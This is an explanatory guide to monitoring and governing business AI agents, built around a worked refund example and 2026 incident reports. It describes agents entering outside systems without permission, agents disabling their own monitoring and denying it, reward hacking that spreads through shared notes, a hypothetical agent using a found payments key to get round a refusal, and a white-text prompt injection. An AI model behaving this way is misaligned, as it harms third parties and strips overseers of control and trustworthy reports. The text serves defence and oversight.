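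A list of allowed sites is too coarse for sites where anyone can publish. An agent allowed to download code from GitHub may also be able to post there. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the agents that took unsanctioned actions in its exercise had internet access so that they could download tools. A company whose agent needs such tools can keep its own copy of them and limit the agent to that copy. It can also let the agent read pages but block it from posting, although a request to read a page can still carry data out in the web address. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to enforce such rules, because otherwise it can usually identify only the site the agent is contacting.

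Since the incident, the Institute has been building finer network controls into these tests, and staff must now justify giving an agent internet access.

An allowlist doesn't suit an agent that researches new suppliers, because nobody knows in advance which sites it will need. The company can instead run the agent in a managed browser or a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the company can wipe after each task. With either one, the company can record every page and form, block downloads, keep employees' saved passwords out of the agent's reach and require approval before the agent submits an order. The recording contains what the supplier's site displayed, but not what the supplier did with the order. If the page confirms ten water filters and a hundred arrive, the company has good evidence of what it ordered but can't tell from the recording what went wrong.

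The company also keeps its own trace. OpenTelemetry's format does not record message content by default, and calls to outside systems are among the best places to turn that recording on. If the shop's trace lacks the text of a call to its own database, the database's log may supply some of it, but the trace is the shop's only record of the courier's booking.

### How the other side can recognise an agent

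When an agent fills in a form through a browser, the website may mistake it for a person. South warns that the open web could become locked down unless sites can reliably authenticate agents. A site that can't tell a customer's purchasing agent from an unwanted scraper may block both.

Signed web requests let a site identify who runs an agent. The operator publishes a public key on its website, and the agent uses the matching private key to sign parts of each request. The site then fetches the public key and checks the signature. This method, HTTP Message Signatures, has been an IETF standard since 2024. Large operators adopted it first. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests, and Cloudflare began checking such signatures for the websites it protects.

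Signing requests is voluntary, and a site can use the signature to block the agent. Operators of unwelcome agents therefore have a reason not to sign, so a missing signature doesn't mean that a person sent the request. A valid signature identifies the operator but doesn't establish what the agent may do or for whom.

Token exchange can supply that authority. The agent presents its token to the shop's sign-in service and asks for a grant addressed to the courier. The courier's sign-in service checks the grant and exchanges it for a token that the courier's own systems accept. Bhushan argues that authority should narrow at each step. The support agent may issue refunds at the shop, but the token it uses at the courier should only let it book a collection.

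OAuth Token Exchange has been an IETF standard since 2020, but companies still need a separate agreement to use it with each other. The courier has to decide which outside sign-in services to trust. It can do that by hand for five large retailers, but doing so for 20,000 small shops would be impractical. Related standards are less mature. According to Bhushan, the IETF's WIMSE group was still defining in November 2026 how running programs should identify themselves across different systems.

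Agent-to-agent protocols standardise how agents communicate. Google released the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its address and the sign-in methods it accepts. Agents can then exchange messages and track a task without exposing their instructions or tools to each other. This protects the courier's methods, but a company can't expect to see through A2A what the courier's agent did. In October 2025, South put MCP ahead of A2A in adoption, but noted wide commercial investment in A2A. We can't tell from that investment how many couriers would accept a booking this way.

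### One collection request, field by field

Suppose the courier accepts all three methods. The shop's agent reads the courier's Agent Card, gets a token through the exchange and sends a signed message. The table shows the main fields in simplified form, with invented values.

| Field | Value | What the courier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Signature key | A key published on the shop's website | Someone holding the shop's private key signed the request |
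| Signature time | Created 10:44:09, expires 10:45:09 | It can reject a copy that arrives later |
| Token issuer | The courier's sign-in service | That service accepted the shop's grant |
| Token audience | The courier's booking system | The token is meant for this system |
| Subject | The shop's business account | Whom to bill |
| Actor | `refund-support` | Which of the shop's agents is making the request |
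| Scope | Book a collection | The agent may not change the shop's billing details |
| Message ID | A new identifier for each message | A second message with this ID is a retry, not a new booking |
| Content | One parcel, the customer's address, Thursday, order 58213 | What the shop's agent asked for |

The courier's agent replies with a task number and a status, such as "submitted". The shop should store the task number in its trace, and the courier should store the order number in its log. If the parcel goes missing, staff at the two companies can then find the right records without matching them by time and address.

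The message leaves out the customer's complaint and the £180 refund because the courier doesn't need them. But this also means the courier can't tell why the agent asked for the collection. If a hidden line in the customer's email had changed the address, every field in the table would still pass its check, and the driver would go to the wrong house.

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes the same problem using the example of an agent that renews a cloud service. The provider receives a properly authenticated request, but not the employee's original instruction or the limits on the agent. It also can't tell whether something the agent read along the way changed the task. The customer could supply its log, but the provider would then have to trust the party whose request it is trying to check.

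The shop could reduce this risk with a rule, applied before the request goes out, that allows a collection only from the delivery address on the order. The courier can't apply this rule because it doesn't have that address.

### Two logs and a missing parcel

Suppose the courier's agent reports that a driver collected the coffee machine, but the customer still has it. The shop has refunded the money and wants the courier to pay for the failed collection. The difficulty builds up from a few premises:

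1. The shop's trace contains the request its agent sent and the reply it received. The shop controls that trace.
2. The courier's log contains the request that arrived and what the courier's agent did next. The courier controls that log.
3. Neither company can inspect the other's systems, and each could lose money.
4. The records may differ because of a software fault, lost data or dishonesty.
5. If they do, neither company has to accept the other's record, and an outsider who reads both may be unable to tell which is right.

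If the courier signed its reply, the shop can show it to anyone, and the courier can't credibly deny having sent it. Signed messages can settle disputes about what the companies told each other, such as whether the booking was for Tuesday or Thursday, but not about whether a driver came to the door. They also don't help if the courier received the request and never replied.

Li and Xia point out that a valid signature, like an intact hash chain, doesn't show whether the record is complete, whether the event took place, whether the evidence is strong enough for a particular decision, or what legal effect the record has.

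*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through several cases in which an investigator must decide whether an agent's emails complied with a rule, using an agent log, a server log and a gateway log. For one email, all three logs show the same recipient and content hash, and the server recorded the user's approval, so the investigator can conclude that the email complied. For another, the agent log has no approval and no identifier linking it to other records, and the company lost the server logs for that hour while moving its storage.

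In a third case, the agent log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes every check. It records three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the missing email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* classifies the missing email as undecidable.

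Giving the agent its own account would have ruled out one of those explanations. The investigator in these cases can at least compare logs from several systems, but the shop and the courier each start with only their own logs.

### Remedies proposed in 2026

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a high standard for such records. A company first chooses which actions to account for, such as messages and tool calls. The record must then contain an entry for each one, with the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence. If anyone, including the agent's operator, changes any of these, a checker should be able to find the altered entry. The proposal deliberately leaves open how to build such a system. Recording every action is the hardest requirement to meet, as the fourth email shows.

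Several projects have agents issue signed receipts for their actions, but they differ in who holds the signing key. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that the agent's own platform signs the receipts in Agent Receipts, an open specification. If a shop signed the receipt for its own request to book a courier, it could show that it hadn't changed the receipt since, but not that the courier had received the request.

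*Notarized Agents* proposes that the receiver, here the courier, sign instead. The courier's signature would carry more weight in a dispute with the courier, because the courier itself would have produced the evidence. This requires the courier's cooperation. It could refuse to sign a receipt for an awkward request, so a contract should treat a missing receipt as a failed booking. The shop could then send another courier the same day instead of arguing about it a month later.

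Receipts can also expose business information. *Notarized Agents* proposes confidential receipts and contrasts them with a commercial product that does not encrypt receipts for their owner. Encryption hides the content, but if the receipts go into a log that others can read, a competitor may still be able to count them. If a shop's collection requests rise from 40 a week in May to 400 in June, the competitor could infer that the shop probably has a faulty product.

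Li and Xia propose a shared "evidence envelope" for each delegated action. It starts with a fixed description of the task and the parties. Each party then adds signed statements about what it authorised, decided or did, and can later add a challenge. The envelope marks known gaps and keeps conflicting statements side by side, so the courier's "collected" and the shop's "not collected" could both stay in it. This would make a dispute easier to examine, though not necessarily to settle. Li and Xia present a design with three worked scenarios but no prototype.

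Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated eight organisations in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. Each organisation issues its agents certificates containing the agent's identifier, organisation, role, issuer, validity period and a signature. Before an agent acts on an outside request, ATI checks the calling agent's certificate and compares that agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions. It then checks each tool call and records allowed actions in a signed, hash-chained log.

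The security tests used two of the organisations, 14 kinds of attack and five models. With all of ATI's checks switched on, the share of attacks contained rose from 43 to 84 per cent. It rose most for attacks that secretly replaced an agent's model, from 0 to 100 per cent. For tampered system prompts, it rose from 27 to 100 per cent. The checks added about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the 3.2 seconds that the collection request took in the refund's trace.

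The simulation ran in a single process, so requests didn't cross a real network between companies that distrusted each other. ATI doesn't protect against instructions hidden in the data a request carries. It checks an agent's set-up only when the request first enters the federation, so if the courier's agent passed the job to a subcontractor's agent, nobody would check the second agent's model or prompt. The experiments measured how many attacks got through, but they didn't test whether the log would help two companies resolve a dispute.

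ATI's checks require the shop to disclose details of its agent to the courier. The agent's identity token contains the approved model, the list of tools and a hash of the system prompt. The courier would learn which model and tools the shop uses, and could tell from the hash each time the prompt changed. In October 2026, Nguyen and Husain looked for similar checks in several open-source tools and found none that let the receiving organisation verify what the calling agent was running.

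A record held by a third party would stop either company from quietly changing its own account. Reid and colleagues discuss shared tamper-evident logs and records that the participants sign. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or company. It also proposes machine-readable legal rules that software checks as the agent acts. The paper lists testing in practice among the open questions.

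| Remedy | Who signs | How far it has got | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's receipts | The shop | An open specification and at least one product | What the shop chooses to hand over |
| Receiver's receipts | The courier | A proposal, compared with existing schemes | The number and timing of requests, if others can read the log |
| Shared evidence envelope | Each party signs its own statements | A design | The task and the companies involved |
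| ATI | The shop's certificate authority and the agents | A simulation and open-source software | The shop's model and tools, and changes to its prompt |
| Third-party record | The parties, with an outside operator | Designs | Who does business with whom, at least to the operator |

A signed reply from the courier, a shared task number and a contract requiring both sides to keep their logs would probably be enough for a £180 coffee machine. None of the signatures can show whether the parcel was collected, so the driver could also photograph it or scan its label on collection. A third-party record makes more sense for large payments between companies that have never dealt with each other.

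These technical records don't determine who has to pay. Blycha and colleagues write that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted its authority. They also cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A company would therefore be unwise to assume it can avoid responsibility for a bad order by blaming the agent that placed it.

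### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents run by AI developers and a government testing body acted on other people's systems without permission. This table lists the best-documented cases, and the dates show how long such activity can continue before anyone notices.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the other side learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | By September |
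| Anthropic, three further incidents | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | Hugging Face already knew, but not whose model it was |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | The Institute, on 28 July | GitHub before the Institute's public report on 4 August |

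Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected this intrusion itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible. Willison notes that Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it still didn't know which language model the agent used. OpenAI identified the model five days later.

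Hugging Face had detailed evidence of what the agent did, while OpenAI knew whose agent it was. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later traced most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research assessed the model's behaviour.

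OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

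The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would probably have lost the evidence of the January incident before anyone looked for it.

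**The UK AI Security Institute.** The delay here was about three days. The Institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The Institute acknowledges that the alert came from general network monitoring. It had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, and such monitoring might have flagged or blocked the activity sooner. The maintainer of an outside software project had already provided one safeguard by refusing code that an agent submitted.

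An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website for Medicare statistics on 19 June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the Australian government, the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents released to parliament. During a review of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office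 learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the Australian side added more than a week. A company whose systems are open to the internet therefore needs an address for such reports that someone checks every few hours, and a way to escalate them.

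More cases came to light in the autumn. MacDonald (2026) writes in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that Reuters revealed OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent notices about "misaligned agent activity" to over 100 organisations by 26 September. That total doesn't show how many of them were broken into. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents and rated two of them critical. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose those two.

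On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety.

### Tests and ordinary business use

Most of the well-documented incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where the agents had instructions to break into a simulated target and ran without some of the safeguards that customers get. A refund agent works under very different conditions. The Institute's ten runs out of 122 and the handful Anthropic found among 141,006 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a business agent will misbehave. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack.

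The Medicare case is closer to ordinary work. The agent was internal and lacked the usual public safeguards, but its task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age. It turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another government body. A company might give its own research agent a similar task, so this incident best shows why to set limits even when a task has nothing to do with security. The instructions can state which sites and methods are acceptable, and the proxy can block the rest.

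The company also has to choose what its monitors examine. When Anthropic replayed the three main incidents against its current safeguards, its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Separate monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor classified the incident as causing no real harm.

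Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they reported that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' statements, because the evidence available to the models had often suggested they were not in a simulation. A monitor on a company's outbound requests can avoid this problem by checking each request's destination and content against a list of permitted actions, without relying on the agent's explanation.

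## Joining the layers into one working system

When the shop's proxy blocks a request to an unknown address, it prevents one leak. To find out why the agent made the request, someone has to connect the proxy's log entry to the customer's email in the trace, the agent's owner in the inventory and anything else the agent did that hour. The separate layers work as one system when staff and software can make these connections fast enough to prevent further harm. The records therefore need shared identifiers and synchronized timestamps, and the company needs a prepared procedure for stopping an agent after an alert.

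### Five identifiers, a common clock and a route to the stop

These are the identifiers for the coffee machine refund, with invented values:

| Identifier | Value | What issues it | Which records need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | `refund-support` | The sign-in service | All of them |
| Owner | Priya | The inventory | The inventory, with dates |
| Task | Trace ID `8c41` | The agent's tracing code | The trace, guardrail verdicts, policy decisions and payments log |
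| Policy decision | `D-20931` | The policy service | The trace and payments log |
| Outside request | `C-7741` | The courier | The trace and the courier's log |

The owner's name belongs in the inventory, not in every log entry, because owners change. The inventory should keep past owners too. If it replaces Priya's name when she hands over the agent in March, someone investigating a refund from February will call the wrong person.

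Payments products may have no field for a trace ID, but many accept a free-text reference with each refund. The gateway can put the trace ID and the decision number there. A small program can then check every few minutes that each refund has one decision number and that no two refunds share one. A refund without a number bypassed the policy service. The gateway should write the reference because an agent could make up a number.

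The steps are only seconds apart, so a small clock error can make them appear in the wrong order. If the payments product's clock is five seconds behind, its log may show the money leaving before the policy service allowed it, as if the agent had bypassed the guardrail. A company can synchronise its own machines and store all times in UTC, but it can't set a vendor's clock. It can measure the vendor's clock error using the planted actions that test whether a log is complete, since it knows when it sent them. Some logs also arrive hours or days late, so an automatic stop can't depend on them.

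The route to the stop needs decisions that people make badly in a hurry. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends writing a containment decision tree in advance. It should cover what a company can isolate without breaking its live systems, and what doing nothing would cost. The shop's version could be short:

| Alert | Automatic response | Who decides what happens next | Cost of a false alarm |
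|---|---|---|---|
| One refused refund | Hold that task | A support employee | One customer waits |
| Three refused refunds in an hour | Hold all refunds but keep answering questions | Priya | Every refund waits |
| A refund without a decision number | Revoke the payments credential | Priya and the gateway's administrator | No refunds until someone issues a new credential |

Each alert should identify the agent, the task and the owner, so that whoever receives it doesn't have to look them up. The hold should stay in place if nobody answers.

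### The £180 refund, layer by layer

Here is the honest refund again, with all the layers in place.

| Layer | What happens | What the shop can look up later |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and identity | The sign-in service issues a token to `refund-support` | The agent, its owner and the token's scope |
| Content guardrail | A classifier gives the customer's email a low score | The score and trace ID |
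| Trace | The tracing code records four model calls and three tool calls | The email, the arguments and the results, with content switched on |
| Customer database | It returns order 58213 | An audit entry for the read |
| Action guardrail | The policy service allows £180 to the original card | Decision `D-20931` and its inputs |
| Payments product | It sends the money | The refund, with both identifiers |
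| Outbound controls | They allow the booking because the courier is on the list and the address matches the order | The destination and the verdict |
| Courier | Its agent books a collection for Thursday | A signed reply with task number `C-7741` |

Suppose an attacker writes about the same order and adds a line in white text telling the agent to pay a card ending in 9027. The classifier misses the line, and the model follows it.

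| Layer | Role in the attack | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and identity | Records nothing unusual | The agent and its token are genuine |
| Content guardrail | Acts, but wrongly | It passes the email and stores a low score |
| Trace | Only records | It contains the white text, the request to pay card 9027 and the refusal |
| Customer database | Only records | Its entry looks like any other read |
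| Action guardrail | Stops the attack | The destination isn't the card that paid, so the policy service refuses the call and holds the task |
| Payments product | Has no data | The call never arrives |
| Outbound controls | Have no data | The agent never gets as far as the booking |
| Courier | Has no data | Nobody contacts it |

The policy service's record on its own looks like a customer asking for the money on a new card. The employee who receives the alert can use the trace ID to open the email and find the white text. Searching other traces for the same line might then reveal three more emails that the agent happened not to obey.

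A dishonest customer can get past every layer by claiming that a working machine arrived broken. The email contains no hidden instruction, the money goes to the original card and the courier collects a real parcel. The shop can detect the lie only by plugging in the returned machine, so it must either wait for that inspection before paying or accept some fraud in exchange for faster refunds.

### Patterns across sessions and agents

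An attacker can also spread one theft over several conversations. For example, the attacker asks for the postcode on an order in one email and the last four digits of the card in a second. In a third, sent from another email address, the attacker uses both to pass as the customer and redirect a delivery. If a different copy of the agent answers each email, all three traces look normal. Someone reviewing the records would miss the connection if they were grouped by agent, but would see the three emails together if they were grouped by order number. It is also useful to group records by customer, by destination account and by the document an agent read before acting.

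Weak signals from separate agents can be strong evidence of a problem when added together. Suppose a large retailer runs five refund agents, and its policy service refuses an average of two refunds a day across all five, mostly because customers ask for the money on a new card. One day, each agent has two refusals. A given agent would have at least two on about 6 per cent of days, and at least one of the five would on about 27 per cent of days, so staff would soon ignore an alert triggered by two refusals from one agent. But a total of ten or more in a day would happen by chance only about once in 59 years.

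That figure is valid only if refusals are independent. If a bank replaces thousands of cards in one week, many honest customers will ask for refunds to new ones, so the alert justifies holding refunds but doesn't prove an attack. Searching for more patterns also produces more false alarms. A company with 1,000 such rules that each misfire once a year will get nearly three false alarms a day.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

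Agents that work from shared notes create a further problem, because one agent's rule-breaking can become an example for the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and fixed each design in writing beforehand. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round.)

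Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task properly. Passing the faulty test counted as cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for only that input. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

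The results below come from gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

Vaid traced the increase from 7 to 33 per cent to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents that received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

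Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the cheat in the record cheated too. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that the record also gives them a method for passing a test no honest solution can pass. The second explanation would account for the spread of rejected cheats. If it is right, deleting them from the record might reduce copying, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

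Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent read six neighbours' unlabelled code. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share stayed at 12 per cent. Warnings worked less well once a cheat was recorded as accepted. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning in that case, against 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

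The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found more copying by an earlier Claude model than by one of OpenAI's, so the ranking may depend on the task. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had read an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The gap was smaller when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, at 39 per cent compared with 32 per cent.

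Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results don't show how often this happens in a customer-service team. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents tried to prove mathematical statements, and cheating started without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. It also says the platform automatically added accepted proofs to a library that the other agents used. tbreak reports that the trick helped clear the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected, but they had no tool for stopping it.

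There is less evidence from real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it isn't yet clear how strong the spread is. In one case, agents probably found the message board where others shared exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

The difference between 7 and 94 per cent is the important result for a company that monitors its agents one at a time. A test of a single agent would have missed most of the risk, because the cause was in the shared record. Suppose a shop's agents share notes on resolved complaints. One agent avoids the £200 approval limit on a £640 refund by splitting it into four payments of £160, and the notes list the case as "resolved". If other agents copy the method, each trace will show a satisfied customer and four permitted refunds. To catch this, the shop needs to record which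 notes each agent read, search for several refunds on one order, and apply the £200 limit to the order's total. It should also wait to label a case "resolved" until something other than the agent has checked it.

### The October 2026 practices for agent incidents

In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA set out ten voluntary practices for agents that act outside their limits. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) urges all organisations that use "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI, to adopt the practices.

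The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed because an attacker directed it, so the white-text email is an ordinary security incident. A control incident would occur if the policy service refused a refund and the agent then found an old payments key in a support ticket and used it to pay the customer anyway.

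The first two practices cover preparation, including limiting access, running drills, and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The next table applies the other eight to the case of the old payments key.

| Stage | Practice | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity | Find refunds without a decision number |
| Detect | Validate and secure monitors | Plant such a refund every week and check that the alert arrives |
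| Respond | Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Copy the trace, the policy decisions and the payments log |
| Respond | Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Revoke the old key, refuse the agent's calls and cancel its scheduled jobs |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Remove keys from other tickets and rerun the task with a dummy payments tool |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties | Tell the payments company and any customer who received the wrong amount |
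| Report | Notify government | Find out which regulators need a report, and by when |
| Report | Share information publicly | Describe the weakness if other companies may have it |

The shop should revoke the key first, even though the list puts evidence before shutdown, because revoking it destroys no evidence and any delay could allow another refund. The shop should not wipe the agent's machine until someone has copied it. If the incident exposed personal data and the breach is notifiable, UK law gives the shop 72 hours to report it to the data-protection regulator.

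Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that the guidance calls for executives to hear the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. At the shop, this means Priya shouldn't restart the agent alone just because complaints are piling up.

The UK AI Security Institute responded to its July incident in a similar sequence, from detection to notification. Information Security Buzz reports that staff contained the incident, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notified the affected users and businesses. The Institute also committed to an independent review with METR.

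Responsibilities are less clear when the agent runs inside a vendor's product. The shop may be able to switch such an agent off but not copy its full trace. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists how to divide duties among developers, deployers and users as work still to do. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, has a section on what providers and customers should each handle, which a buyer could use to draft a contract. Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* (2026) observes that few organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents. Parnes's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) objects that the practices leave victims exposed. A company affected by another organisation's agent does still depend largely on its own logs and on whether the agent's operator gets in touch.

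### Keeping agents away from their monitors

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. To prevent this, an agent's account should not have permission to change what its trace records, edit alert rules, delete logs or approve its own calls.

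Preventing an agent from changing its own monitoring is easy for a refund agent but harder for a coding agent that maintains the company's servers, because the monitoring software runs on those servers too. The coding agent can propose a change to the monitoring, and a person can review and apply it from a different account. A company can test this separation by signing in with the agent's credentials and trying to switch off the agent's trace.

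The company also needs an alarm for missing data. If tracing stops while the payments log still shows new refunds, the gateway should hold further refunds until someone finds out why.

### Three checks with one shared weakness

If three checks each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their failures are independent, all three miss the same attack 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of the time. But if a single cause defeats all three checks in 5 per cent of attacks, the combined miss rate is about 5 per cent, fifty times higher.

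More generally, if each check misses a fraction *m* of attacks and a shared cause defeats all of them in a fraction *c*, then *n* checks together miss

*c* + (1 − *c*) × ((*m* − *c*) / (1 − *c*))ⁿ.

| Number of checks | Missed if independent | Missed with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 5.00% |

The second check nearly halves the miss rate, but the next four add almost nothing. Reducing the shared cause from 5 to 2 per cent would help far more than any number of extra checks of the same kind.

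Checks in agent systems often fail for the same reason. Three classifiers that receive only the text of an email will all miss a false invoice whose wording matches a genuine one. Several checks may run in one gateway and stop together when it freezes, or depend on one administrator's account. An AI monitor built on a model similar to the agent's may accept the same false premise. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The October guidance warns against relying solely on such monitors. However, a monitor that uses the same model as the agent doesn't always make the same mistake. In Vaid's experiment, the AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed.

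A company can measure how much the checks' misses overlap by sending 200 planted attacks to a test copy of the agent and letting every check finish, even after one has raised an alarm. If each of the three checks misses 20 attacks and their misses are independent, about 0.2 of the 200 should get past all three on average. If ten do, a shared cause affects roughly 5 per cent of the attacks, and the company can look for it in those ten. Even if none do, a shared cause could affect up to about 1.5 per cent of attacks.

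More layers add safety only if they use different information and fail for different reasons. The refund checks combine well because the classifier reads the email, the policy service compares card numbers, and the payments product enforces a daily cap regardless of the other two results. But three checks that each wrongly stop 1 per cent of legitimate tasks will together stop nearly 3 per cent, and each new product may hold credentials that an attacker can steal.

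### One vendor's product or open standards

A company can buy most of the connections between layers from one vendor, as with Microsoft's Agent 365. Alternatively, it can join separate products itself through open standards, such as OAuth for access, OpenTelemetry for traces, AuthZEN for policy decisions and SCIM for removing accounts.

The best reason to buy the vendor's product is that its layers are already joined. The registry, the employee directory and the access controls use the same identifiers, so an administrator can go from an alert to the agent's owner and block the agent without writing any code. A company whose agents mostly run in Microsoft's products may get a working system in weeks. At $15 a month each, licences for 40 people cost $600 a month. Two engineers maintaining an open design might cost $25,000 a month, as much as about 1,700 licences.

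A single vendor's tools cover other companies' clouds and local agents less completely than the vendor's own products. Relying on one vendor also means that one fault can affect several controls at once. If the same product writes the log, raises alerts from it and provides the means to stop an agent, a fault like the missing Copilot Studio events can remove the evidence and disable the alert together.

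With open standards, a company can follow one task across several vendors, replace a product without losing its history, and keep a copy of the evidence that no single vendor controls. But the company has to maintain the connections. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI are still changing, so an update to one agent can rename a field and silently break an alert. A company's own gateway can fail as badly as a vendor's product, as LiteLLM's customers found when attackers got malicious versions into its releases.

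For most companies that already depend on one large vendor, a mixed design makes more sense than either extreme. The vendor can manage identities and permissions for the agents on its platform. The company can export the logs daily to storage that the vendor's administrators can't change, and set its spending limits in the payments product. Before signing, the company should check that exported records keep their identifiers and that an alert from another product can trigger the vendor's mechanism for stopping an agent.

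### "You can't govern what you can't see"

Microsoft has summed up the case for tools like Agent 365 as "you can't govern what you can't see". NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) supports the main idea, calling a network inventory foundational because a company needs to know what it has before it can rank the risks.

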